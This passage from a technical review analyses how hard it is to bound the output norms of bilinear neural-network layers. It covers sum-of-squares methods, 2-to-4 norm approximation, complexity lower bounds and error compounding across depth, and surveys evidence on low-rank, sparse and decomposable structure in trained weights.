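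The largest singular value of the unfolding takes little compute to find, even when the tensor is too large to write out, because it depends only on the inner products between the outputs' interaction matrices. These can be computed from W, V and P. If hidden unit h multiplies w·x by v·x and hidden unit k multiplies w′·x by v′·x, the inner product of their interaction matrices is ½[(w·w′)(v·v′) + (w·v′)(v·w′)]. The mixing matrix P then combines these inner products into a matrix with one row per output.

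### How sum-of-squares improves on it

The unfolding bound treats equal products as if they were unrelated. In the example from the first section, the squared output length is

9x₁⁴ + 22x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴.

This is a quadratic form in the vector z = (x₁², √2x₁x₂, x₂²), which has length 1 whenever the input does. The unfolding corresponds to the matrix with rows (9, 0, 3), (0, 8, 0) and (3, 0, 1). Its largest eigenvalue is 10, whose square root is about 3.16.

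Other matrices give the same polynomial, because x₁² times x₂² equals the square of x₁x₂. Lowering both 3s by t and raising the 8 by t changes the matrix but not the polynomial. At t = 4/3, the largest eigenvalue falls to 28/3, which is the exact answer. Subtracting this matrix from 28/3 times the identity matrix leaves a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The polynomial of any such matrix can be written as a sum of squares, and here that sum gives the identity that proved the bound in the first section.

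A degree-four sum-of-squares certificate comes from searching all the equivalent matrices for the one with the smallest top eigenvalue. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem solvable to any fixed accuracy in polynomial time. For the layer with outputs x₁² − x₂² and 2x₁x₂, it finds the exact value of 1. It is exact for any bilinear layer with two or three inputs, because Hilbert proved in 1888 that every nonnegative quartic form in two or three variables is a sum of squares. With four or more inputs, the value it finds can be inexact.

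If the bound is not tight enough, one can tighten it by allowing squares of higher-degree polynomials. Ghosh shows that, for a degree-d polynomial in n variables on the unit sphere, one can get within a factor of (n/q)^(d/2 − 1) of its maximum in time n^O(q), up to a constant that depends on d. The bound from level q of the sum-of-squares hierarchy, which uses polynomials of degree up to q, is at least this good. The squared output length has degree four, so the factor for the length itself is √(n/q). Halving this factor requires a q four times as large, which raises the running time to roughly its fourth power. Ghosh's guarantees are better for polynomials with few terms or no negative coefficients.

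Even degree four requires a lot of memory. A layer with 4,096 inputs has about 8.4 million pairwise products, so the matrix in the semidefinite program has about 7 × 10¹³ entries and would take up about 280 terabytes in single precision. The unfolding bound needs only a matrix with one row and one column per output.

### Better algorithms for layers of squares

One family of layers has better guarantees than √n. The 2-to-4 norm of a matrix A with rows aᵢ is the maximum of (Σᵢ(aᵢ·x)⁴)^(1/4) over unit vectors x. *Hypercontractivity, Sum-of-Squares Proofs, and their Applications* (Barak, Brandão and colleagues, 2014) shows that the square of this norm equals the spectral norm of an order-three tensor. This is the weight tensor of a bilinear layer with outputs (aᵢ·x)², where W and V are equal and P is the identity. The squared norm is therefore the length of the layer's longest output on a unit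 input, and an error of a factor g in the norm becomes a factor g² in that length.

*Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2→q Norm, and Applications* (Hopkins and Tiegel, 2026) gives an algorithm that approximates the 2-to-4 norm within a factor of d^(1/8), where d is the number of inputs. The corresponding factor for the output length is d^(1/4), or 8 for 4,096 inputs. The algorithm computes eigenvalues of a specially constructed family of matrices and also returns an input that comes within the same factor of the maximum. For n units with squared activations, the number of steps is proportional to n²d² + nd³. With 16,384 units and 4,096 inputs, that expression is about 6 × 10¹⁵, which is feasible on current hardware if the constant is modest. Hopkins and Tiegel also prove that a sum-of-squares certificate achieves the same factor, though finding it takes much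 longer.

The baseline they improve on, d^(1/4) for the norm, is the unfolding bound. A simpler bound uses only A's longest row and largest singular value. The sum of (aᵢ·x)⁴ is at most the largest (aᵢ·x)² times the sum of all the (aᵢ·x)², so the output length is at most the length of the longest row times the largest singular value. Hopkins and Tiegel credit the resulting guarantee to Steinberg, and a better one to Guth, Maldague and Urschel. Both depend on the number of units instead of the number of inputs.

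| Method | Factor for the output length | With 4,096 inputs and 16,384 units |
|---|---|---|
| Unfolding | d^(1/2) | 64 |
| Longest row times largest singular value | n^(1/4) | 11.3 |
| Guth, Maldague and Urschel | n^(1/6) | 5.0 |
| Hopkins and Tiegel | d^(1/4) | 8 |

The last column ignores constants. At this width, the older method of Guth, Maldague and Urschel has the better guarantee. Hopkins and Tiegel's bound is better only when n exceeds d^(3/2), which is 262,144 units for 4,096 inputs. They focus on statistics problems, where the rows are data points and n is typically at least d².

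Sum-of-squares can also tighten the bound computed from the longest row and the largest singular value. Barak and colleagues show that it can reduce the error in the squared output length to below ε times the square of that bound, for any ε > 0. A later improvement that Hopkins and Tiegel cite does this in time n^O(1/ε²), which is polynomial for fixed ε, but the exponent is of order 100 when ε = 0.1.

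Any ordinary bilinear layer can be written as a layer of squares followed by a linear map, because any product is a difference of two squares, 4ab = (a + b)² − (a − b)². Bounding the two stages separately gives a valid bound but ignores cancellation. The layer from the first section is a combination of 3x₁², x₂², (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)². The vector of these squares has a maximum length of √11, and the map that combines them can lengthen a vector by a factor of up to √2. This gives a bound of √22, or about 4.69, which is worse than the Frobenius norm.

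These factors are worst-case limits, so the error for a particular layer may be smaller. One can check how large it could be by comparing the upper bound with the longest output that a search finds, without knowing the exact spectral norm. In the layer from the first section, the input (1, 0) gives an output of length 3 and the unfolding bound is 3.16, so the bound is at most 5.4% too high. If the gap is small, the bound is tight for that layer, even if the same method does badly on other tensors.

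### Lower bounds after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Barak and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the 2-to-4 norm of matrices of size n within a factor of 1 + 1/n^1.01. Like Hillar and Lim's accuracy limit, this rules out only very precise answers. They also rule out approximation within any constant factor, but for this they assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that solving 3-SAT with m variables takes time at least 2^(cm) for some constant c > 0.

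That hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))), up to a polynomial factor, along with a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model independently found another such algorithm. Fortnow points out that consequences of the hypothesis may still be true, but they now need other support.

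The assumption needed for the constant-factor result depends on the size of the matrices in its proof. Tensor products are one way to widen the gap between two possible norms. The tensor product of a matrix with itself has one row for each pair of rows and one column for each pair of columns, and its 2-to-4 norm is the square of the original norm. If satisfiable formulas give a norm of 1 and unsatisfiable ones give at most 0.9, then taking the product of k copies keeps the first norm at 1 and lowers the second to at most 0.9^k, but it also increases the number of columns from d to d^k.

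The gap in the NP-hardness result is only about 1/n, so widening it to a constant would take combining about n copies of the matrix. The result would have more than 2^n columns, so trying every assignment of the variables would be faster. Barak and colleagues therefore start from an earlier reduction by Harrow and Montanaro, which comes from the theory of quantum proofs and already has a constant gap. For 3-SAT with n variables and a number of clauses proportional to n, it leads to a matrix of size exp(√n polylog n), where polylog n is some fixed power of log n. A polynomial-time algorithm with any constant approximation factor would then solve 3-SAT in time exp(√n polylog n).

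The October algorithm is much slower than that. It divides the exponent n by roughly √(log n)/log log n, whereas a contradiction would require an exponent of about √n. The constant-factor result therefore still holds under the weaker assumption that 3-SAT cannot be solved in time exp(√n polylog n). Barak and colleagues note that they need less than the full hypothesis. One summary in their introduction, however, rules out constant-factor approximation "unless SAT can be solved in exp(o(n))" time, meaning time whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Since 3-SAT can now be solved that fast, this version no longer rules out such an approximation.

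They also prove a stronger statement, which rules out approximation factors that grow with the size m of the matrix, such as exp((log m)^0.4). By the same calculation, this statement requires 3-SAT to take longer than exp(n^c) for a certain c below 1. The October algorithm is too slow to violate that requirement for any such c, because its exponent, n log log n/√(log n), eventually exceeds n^c. So the stronger statement also still holds, assuming that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time exp(n^c) with c < 1.

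These assumptions used to follow from a hypothesis that had withstood more than 25 years of attempts to refute it. Now that it has been refuted, they must be assumed separately, and the long failure to find faster algorithms looks like weaker evidence than it did before October 2026. Still, reducing the exponent from almost n to about √n would be a much larger advance than the one that refuted the hypothesis.

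For networks of realistic size, the assumption matters less than the scale of the construction. Even without the logarithmic factors, a formula with 10,000 variables leads to a matrix of size e^100, or about 3 × 10⁴³. A layer with 4,096 inputs could encode a formula of at most about 69 variables, which ordinary 3-SAT software solves almost instantly. The theorem is about growth as networks get ever larger, so it gives no reason to expect a bad approximation factor at width 4,096.

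### Limits on one method, and a conjecture about all of them

Harrow, Natarajan and Wu used the same reduction to prove a limit on sum-of-squares that needs no unproved assumption. Hopkins and Tiegel report that approximating the 2-to-4 norm within any constant factor takes at least log d levels, up to factors of log log d. Each level raises the power of d in the running time, so this many levels take more than polynomial time. Hopkins and Tiegel combine this result with the tensor-product trick to show that approximating the norm within a factor of d^(1/p) takes at least p levels, up to logarithmic factors. So for any fixed number of levels, some layers of squares have a gap that grows as a power of the width.

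This applies only to sum-of-squares, and another kind of algorithm could do better. Hopkins and Tiegel leave open whether there is a polynomial-time algorithm with factor d^ε for every ε > 0.

For general tensors, there is evidence that the answer is no. *From Reverse Detection–Estimation Gaps to Computational Lower Bounds for Norm Approximation* (Tang, Han and Zhang, 2026) starts from a statistical problem about cumulants, which measure how far data depart from a normal distribution. The problem is to decide whether the cumulant tensor of order d is zero or has a spectral norm of at least s. No fast method is known for this when s is small, but the tensor itself can be estimated quickly, with an error whose spectral norm is at most r, where r is much smaller than s.

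The estimate has norm at most r if the true tensor is zero, and at least s − r otherwise. An algorithm that approximated spectral norms within a factor well below s/r would therefore solve the decision problem. If that problem is hard, so is the approximation. For symmetric tensors with p values per index, the argument excludes polynomial-time approximation within factors that grow more slowly than

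p^(d/4 − 1/2)/(log p)^(9d/2).

Any symmetric tensor of order three is the weight tensor of some bilinear layer with p inputs and p outputs, so the result applies to such layers. For them the numerator is p^(1/4), compared with the √p that the unfolding guarantees.

Tang and colleagues conjecture that the decision problem is hard, meaning that no polynomial-time test can distinguish the two cases. They prove this only for low-degree polynomials of the data. Such polynomials have predicted the limits of fast algorithms in many statistical problems, but researchers have found counterexamples, including some published in 2025 and 2026, to broad versions of the principle that when low-degree polynomials fail, all fast algorithms fail. Tang and colleagues therefore assume the principle only for their own model.

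At realistic sizes, the logarithmic denominator is far larger than the numerator. For order three and p = 4,096, the numerator is 8 and the denominator is (log 4,096)^13.5, or about 2.6 × 10¹². The resulting lower bound on the approximation factor is about 3 × 10⁻¹², which is uninformative because the factor is always at least 1. The bound exceeds 1 only when p reaches about 10¹³⁴. These figures only show the scale, because the theorem leaves a constant unspecified. The denominator may be an artefact of the proof. Without it, the bound at p = 4,096 would be 8, a significant limit on approximation.

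### What follows from P ≠ NP alone

One constant-factor hardness result assumes only P ≠ NP, but it applies to a differently shaped set of inputs. The p-to-q norm of a matrix is the largest q-norm its output can have when the input's p-norm, the p-th root of Σ|xᵢ|^p, is at most 1. *Inapproximability of Matrix p→q Norms* (Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) proves that for p < q this norm is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor, provided that 2 lies outside the range from p to q. This covers the 3-to-4 norm, so the longest output of a layer of squares is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor when the inputs satisfy Σ|xᵢ|³ ≤ 1. The result does not cover the 2-to-4 norm, for which the inputs form an ordinary ball.

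Bhattiprolu and colleagues explain why hardness is difficult to prove for the ball. A typical hardness proof assigns a block of inputs to each variable of a logical puzzle and is designed so that good solutions of the puzzle produce large outputs. But with fourth powers, an input can also produce a large output by putting all its length into a few blocks, which represent only a small part of the puzzle. For other values of p and q, the proof avoids this problem by first establishing hardness for a norm that is larger for spread-out vectors.

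A 2018 paper reported no known constant-factor NP-hardness result for the 2-to-4 norm or for general polynomials over the ball, and Hopkins and Tiegel list none in 2026. These papers therefore don't show that a polynomial-time algorithm that always came within 1% of the spectral norm would imply P = NP. Showing that would take a new proof. P versus NP remains open. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that a Claude model's proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart about the number of arithmetic steps needed to compute certain polynomials, passed automated checks. Even if that proof is right, it does not settle P versus NP.

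A rough bound can be provably easy to compute even when the exact answer is NP-hard, as it is for one output of a bilinear layer over a box. Let Q be the output's interaction matrix, and let M be the largest absolute value of xᵀQx when every entry of x lies between −1 and 1. If x and y can be different points of the box, the largest value of yᵀQx is at least M. It is also at most 2M, because yᵀQx = uᵀQu − vᵀQv, where u = (x + y)/2 and v = (x − y)/2 both lie in the box. A semidefinite program gives an upper bound on this largest value that is too high by at most a factor of Grothendieck's constant, which is less than 1.783. The result is therefore also an upper bound on M, and it is at most 3.57 times M for any number of inputs.

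### How errors compound with depth

A factor of 3.57 or 8 may be acceptable for a single layer, but the errors multiply in a stack. Suppose that the output of layer i is never longer than Bᵢ times the squared length of its input. Each layer squares the bound from the layer before, so for four layers and unit inputs the output length is at most

B₄ × B₃² × B₂⁴ × B₁⁸.

If each Bᵢ is too high by a factor g, the product for four layers is too high by a factor of g^(1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = g^15. For L layers, the factor is g^(2^L − 1). With g = 2, the four-layer factor is 32,768. Hopkins and Tiegel's algorithm guarantees g = 8 for a layer of squares with 4,096 inputs, and with that g the four-layer factor is about 3.5 × 10¹³.

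Two stacked copies of the layer from the first section have a longest output of about 28.46. The exact spectral norm gives a bound of 28.51, the unfolding 31.6 and the Frobenius norm 76.4. The Frobenius bound is 39% too high for one layer and 168% too high for two.

To keep the product within a factor of 2, each layer's bound must be accurate to 4.7% for four layers and to 0.07% for ten. For 19 layers, the required accuracy is about 1.3 parts in a million, which is finer than the two parts in a million that Hillar and Lim proved NP-hard to reach for 512 inputs. Accepting a rough bound on the product therefore doesn't remove the need for high precision in a deep enough stack when using this method.

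Even exact norms can give a loose bound, because an input that maximizes one layer's output may produce little output from the next. Suppose the first layer outputs 10x₁² and x₂², and the second layer outputs the square of its second input. The exact norms are 10 and 1, so the product bound is 1 × 10² = 100. But the final output is x₂⁴, which never exceeds 1 on unit inputs.

Treating the whole stack as one polynomial avoids this mismatch, but its guarantee is no better. One output of four bilinear layers has degree 16, and Ghosh's factor for fixed q grows as n⁷. Bounding the layers one at a time with the unfolding also gives n⁷, relative to the product of the exact norms. The last layer adds nothing to this factor because it needs only an eigenvalue. For n = 4,096, n⁷ is about 2 × 10²⁵.

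The compounding matters much less when the bound is used to find how large an input can be before the output might exceed some limit. The output of four layers grows as the sixteenth power of the input's length, so a bound that is 32,768 times too high shrinks the certified radius around zero by a factor of only about 1.92, the sixteenth root of 32,768. For any depth, the radius shrinks by a factor of less than g. But this helps only if the inputs can be kept small. When their length is fixed, the full factor of 32,768 applies to the output.

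## How low-rank, sparse or decomposable are trained weights?

The proofs use hard instances built from graphs, logical formulas and random numbers. Trained weights come from gradient descent on data, and several groups have measured how much simpler their structure is. Some of this structure appeared in ordinary training. In other cases researchers imposed it, and those findings don't apply to networks trained without the constraint. To check that the weights outside this structure could be removed, almost all the researchers tested the network on data instead of proving a bound for every input.

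### Image classifiers with one bilinear layer

Some of the clearest low-rank structure is in the small classifiers that Pearce and colleagues trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images). Each classifier has a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear map to the class scores, so every class has its own interaction matrix. A class's score for an input x is the sum of λ(v·x)² over its matrix's eigenvectors v, where λ is the eigenvalue of v.

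For the digit 5, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues are large enough to matter. The top two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors mostly respond to signs that the image is not a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. Keeping a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowers test accuracy by about 0.01%, or about one of MNIST's 10,000 test images.

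The top eigenvectors also hardly depend on the random starting weights. Their cosine similarity between training runs (the cosine of the angle between them) is 0.8 to 0.9 and tends to be higher for larger models. Two unrelated directions in several hundred dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity below 0.05.

Strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step, pushes these networks toward low rank, although the training doesn't explicitly require it. A hidden unit contributes p(w·x)(v·x) to the output, where p is its column of the mixing matrix, and the size of this contribution depends on the product s of the lengths of p, w and v. Weight decay acts roughly like a penalty of |p|² + |w|² + |v|², which is at least 3s^(2/3) for a given s. One unit of size 1 has a minimum penalty of 3, while eight units of size 1/8 have a minimum total of 6. Weight decay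 therefore favors concentrating the computation in a few units, which keeps the rank low because each unit adds at most two to the rank of an interaction matrix.

Pearce and colleagues measure effective rank by squaring the sum of the absolute eigenvalues and dividing by the sum of their squares. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the result is k. For a 512-by-512 symmetric matrix of independent Gaussian entries, it would be about 370. By this measure, weight decay lowers the rank. The body of the paper reports that adding noise to the training images also lowers it, but the measurements in the appendix show that noise increases the number of important eigenvectors. The appendix is more reliable because it gives the numbers. Shifting the training images by up to seven pixels raises the rank too, because the network then needs separate eigenvectors for the same stroke in different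 places. More varied data may well mean higher rank in general, and MNIST is among the most uniform image datasets.

Pearce and colleagues tested all of this on ordinary digits, which can miss changes in how a network responds to other inputs. In another experiment, they used the eigenvectors alone, without running the network, to build masks that make the classifier mistake one digit for another when added to an image. For a classifier trained without input noise, they confined the mask to pixels near the edge that are active in fewer than 1% of images, and it still did more damage than a scrambled version of itself. Accuracy on ordinary digits barely depends on those pixels, so it would not reveal whether a truncated network responds to them differently. The largest discarded eigenvalue would bound the change in a single score on all unit inputs, but they report accuracy instead.

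### Large eigenvalues and a bulk

Language models are a harder case, partly because a middle transformer layer has no short list of class scores. Pearce and colleagues instead took their output directions from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each vector inside the model as a combination of a few of them. They studied three transformers with bilinear layers. One had 33 million parameters and was trained on simple children's stories. The other two had 162 million and 335 million parameters and were trained on web text.

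With one eigenvector per feature, the approximate activation has an average correlation of about 0.65 with the true activation. With two, the correlation exceeds 0.75 for most features. That is surprisingly good for two directions out of hundreds, but a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only 56% of the variance. These figures cover only inputs on which the feature is active, and correlations are generally lower on other inputs.

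The apparent rank depends on how long the autoencoder was trained. Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before. The average correlation for two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoders' reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The layer's weights did not change, so these results concern particular output directions. Two eigenvectors approximate some other directions in the same layer poorly, and a bound on the whole output vector has to cover those too.

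One feature roughly shows what the approximation leaves out. It is active after words like "not" and "never" when the text so far leans negative, and it makes positive words such as "good" more likely. Its interaction matrix has two eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, that are far from the rest. Pearce and colleagues chose this example because it was clean, and they compare its spectrum with that of a random symmetric matrix.

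They report a standard deviation of 0.004 for the typical interaction between two different input features. If the entries of the 512-by-512 matrix vary by about as much, a random matrix with the same spread would have eigenvalues between roughly −0.18 and 0.18. The two outliers are more than three times as large as that, too large to be noise. But the squared entries would then add up to about 4.2, of which the two outliers contribute 0.82, or about a fifth, and the other 510 eigenvalues contribute the rest. If those 510 resemble the eigenvalues of the random matrix, dropping them could change the output on a unit input by up to 0.18, which is over a quarter of the largest value the feature can reach.

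On data, the two-eigenvector version has a correlation of 0.66 with the true activation, or 0.76 when the feature is active. The estimate is crude, but "a few strong directions plus many weak ones" describes this matrix better than "low-rank".

### Rank across several layers

A layer can look full-rank on its own and still do something simple inside a network. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) trained a stack of three bilinear layers on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and measured its rank with two methods. The usual method computes the singular values of each layer's unfolded tensor. Their own algorithm accounts for the whole network. It first works upwards, rewriting each layer so that its output directions are orthonormal and moving the remainder into the next layer. It then works back down, computing how much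 each direction between two layers contributes to the network's full weight tensor.

The internal vectors have 256 dimensions. The table shows the effective number of dimensions at each point, a count that gives little weight to directions with small singular values.

| Point in the network | Each layer alone | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After the first bilinear layer | 165.9 | 3.3 |
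| After the second | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After the third | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The left column is evidence against low rank. Dooms and colleagues conclude from the long tails of singular values that none of the layers is low-rank by itself. The last row shows why the two columns are compatible. The third layer produces vectors that vary in 229 effective dimensions, but the final linear map turns them into ten class scores, so at most ten of those dimensions can affect the scores.

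The numbers near the input are very low because the network's input includes a constant 1, which lets the network represent linear terms as products with that constant. These products make up about 90% of the norm of the first two layers' interaction matrices, so those layers are almost linear. Without the constant, the effective dimension is about 14 at every point, which Dooms and colleagues believe reflects the data.

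This result may not carry over to networks that need their depth. The three-layer model has a test accuracy of 85.4%, but a model with one bilinear layer already gets 83.8%. If the extra depth does little, we would expect to find two nearly linear layers. Training again used strong weight decay and input noise, but no penalty on rank.

Dooms and colleagues could remove about 70% of the 256 dimensions (leaving about 77) without losing accuracy, and about 90% (leaving about 26) with a small loss. They also prove an error bound, which few others in this area do. The full tensor of a three-layer network has 15 places where the algorithm can cut dimensions. If each cut removes at most a share ε²/15 of the squared norm, the Frobenius norm of the total error is at most ε times that of the original tensor. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so this bounds the error on every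 input. However, they connect the 70% figure to test accuracy rather than to a value of ε, and they leave a bound on the loss to future work.

The method should work for much wider layers. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the width, but memory runs out first. At a width of 4,096, one layer's tensor takes about 275 gigabytes in single precision.

### Structure that singular values miss

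Most networks are not stacks of bilinear layers, but Pearce and colleagues made the gated layers of TinyLlama, an existing language model with 1.1 billion parameters, bilinear by gradually removing their nonlinear function. This raised the model's loss by about 0.05. In unmodified networks, the spectrum of a weight matrix can be a poor guide to its structure.

Suppose three ReLU units receive the same two inputs, and their weight vectors d₁, d₂ and d₃ have length 1 and lie at 120° to one another. The matrix with these three rows has two equal singular values, √1.5, so its spectrum is flat and shows no preferred direction. If the input is d₁, the units receive 1, −½ and −½, and the ReLUs turn this into 1, 0 and 0. Shrinking or deleting the second and third rows would not change the output for this input. The inputs d₂ and d₃ likewise need only one row each.

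In this arrangement, which researchers call superposition, the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. It works well only if the concepts seldom occur together. For the input d₁ + d₂, for example, the first two units receive ½ each instead of 1. The structure is present when an input contains one concept but breaks down when it contains several, which makes it hard to use in a bound that must hold for every input.

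Parameter decomposition looks for this kind of structure in networks that are already trained. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach, treating all of a network's weights as one vector and splitting it into a sum of components such that each input needs only a few of them. This takes a lot of memory because each component is as large as the network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead splits the weights into smaller, rank-one pieces and learns a function that predicts which pieces matter for a given input, whereas the original method picked a fixed number of components with the highest attribution scores (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025).

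The most ambitious version so far is in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which decomposes a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder term that makes the sum exact. The method can handle superposition because it allows more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. (The matrix in the example has rank two but needs three pieces.) The training objective for the decomposition rewards using few subcomponents per input, provided that any combination of the others can be ablated (removed or scaled down) without much change in the output.

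With 100 unneeded subcomponents, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to choose which to delete, even before counting partial deletions, so nobody can check every combination. The earlier method tried random combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the combination that does the most damage and train the decomposition to withstand it.

They find subcomponents with recognisable roles. Many of these are in attention layers and are spread over several attention heads, the parallel units that make up such a layer. They also report a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than with transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate a layer. As a proof of concept, they change the model's predictions about emotions by editing its weights by hand.

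The model was trained in the ordinary way, so this is evidence that decomposability arises without being a training objective, although the decomposition method looks for sparse explanations and is therefore more likely to find them. It is not evidence of low rank, because different inputs need different subcomponents, even though each input needs only a few, and all the subcomponents together make up the full matrix.

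The adversarial test is stricter than checking test accuracy, but it gives only a lower bound on the worst damage because the search can miss a more damaging combination. The adversary can choose only what to ablate, since the inputs come from a text dataset. An input that combined many concepts at once, like d₁ + d₂ above, could need far more subcomponents than any ordinary sentence.

### Neurons as the parts

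A transformer's feedforward layers can also be decomposed without any search. Each neuron (hidden unit) adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the layer's output, so the layer is exactly the sum of its neurons. For years most researchers thought neurons were the wrong parts to study, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation for this was superposition.

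Work published in 2026 has challenged that view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and used neurons to trace circuits. Cammarata went much further in October, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata calls the essay, which comes from the interpretability company Goodfire, a working hypothesis.

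One of its examples is InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the model's last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Engineers had developed these improvements to help deep layers learn, not to make them readable. On this account, a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars detects V-shapes.

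In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its poles. According to the passages quoted by thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. For the older GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

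With a sample of 500, chance could shift the 70% by only about four percentage points. The definition of "one meaning" is a much larger source of doubt. By Cammarata's standard, a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself" has one meaning, because each meaning grew out of the last. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks this standard is too loose and still sees several unrelated meanings in some of the examples, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. thezvi also warns against reading the change from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable.

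In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic used a narrower test that considers both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are otherwise unrelated, but both answers begin with "John", which is what the neuron adds. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

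Shone and Dunlap also report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent related concepts, but the fact itself is spread over all of them, which makes it harder to analyse the parts separately.

Neither study constrained the language models it examined, and both drew their conclusions from samples of behaviour. Nanda's other objection matters more for certification. According to Hindustan Times, the objection is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture, and that a neuron that looks harmless might do something quite different in combination with another. A bound on a layer's output has to cover every combination of neurons that some input can produce.

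### Networks trained to be sparse

Networks can be trained to have sparse weights if ordinary training does not make them sparse enough. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in their sparsest models.

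They then took 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string, and looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do each one. An algorithm switched off as many nodes (neurons or other single channels) as possible by freezing them at their average activation over the training data. At the same level of performance, the circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with a similar overall loss.

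The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and an attention head copies the result to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the explanation uses only 9. The other 32 hardly matter on the task data, but a statement about all inputs would have to cover them too.

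This structure is entirely imposed. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and they don't expect sparse models to reach the frontier. This difference is also evidence that dense models lack this kind of sparsity. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, but that this is not true of the dense models in the study, which include Pythia-70m, an ordinary 70-million-parameter language model.

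Sparsity alone wouldn't exclude the hard instances, because the layer that Hillar and Lim build from a graph in their proof is itself sparse. Each of its outputs, except for a few, is a single product of two inputs.

Gao and colleagues trained sparse networks alongside dense ones, with maps that translate internal vectors between the two. When they changed the "quote type" channel of a sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the wrong quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

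Gao and colleagues' best evidence that a circuit can reveal more than the task data comes from a task in which the model must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. In the circuit, one attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and a second checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues inferred that a long list would dilute the average. When they tried longer nested lists, the complete sparse model got them wrong, and so did dense models of similar ability.

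## When does structure in the weights make a bound provable?

If deleting part of a network barely changes its test accuracy, that part rarely matters on test data, but certifying a bound requires a theorem whose conditions one can check on the weights. Such theorems exist for several kinds of structure. The computation they require ranges from solving a single eigenvalue problem to far more than anyone could carry out.

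### Inputs that never mix

For some layers the worst case is easy to read off. Take

y₁ = 3x₁² + x₂²
y₂ = x₁² − 2x₂²

The input (1, 0) gives the output (3, 1), and (0, 1) gives (1, −2). Every other unit input gives a weighted average of these two vectors, because x₁² and x₂² add up to 1. A weighted average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them, so the spectral norm is √10, the length of (3, 1).

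The same argument works whenever all the interaction matrices have the same eigenvectors, which happens exactly when they commute (the order of multiplication doesn't matter). It doesn't apply to the layer from the first section, which has one diagonal matrix and one with zeros on the diagonal. These matrices don't commute, and the layer's worst input lies between the eigenvectors of one and those of the other.

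Orthogonally decomposable tensors are a special case. Such a tensor is a sum of components, each with a coefficient λ, a unit output direction u and a unit input direction v. Each component adds λ(v·x)²u to the output. The input directions are orthogonal to one another, and so are the output directions. The spectral norm is then the largest coefficient in absolute value. The averaging argument uses only the orthogonality of the input directions, so the output directions could be any unit vectors.

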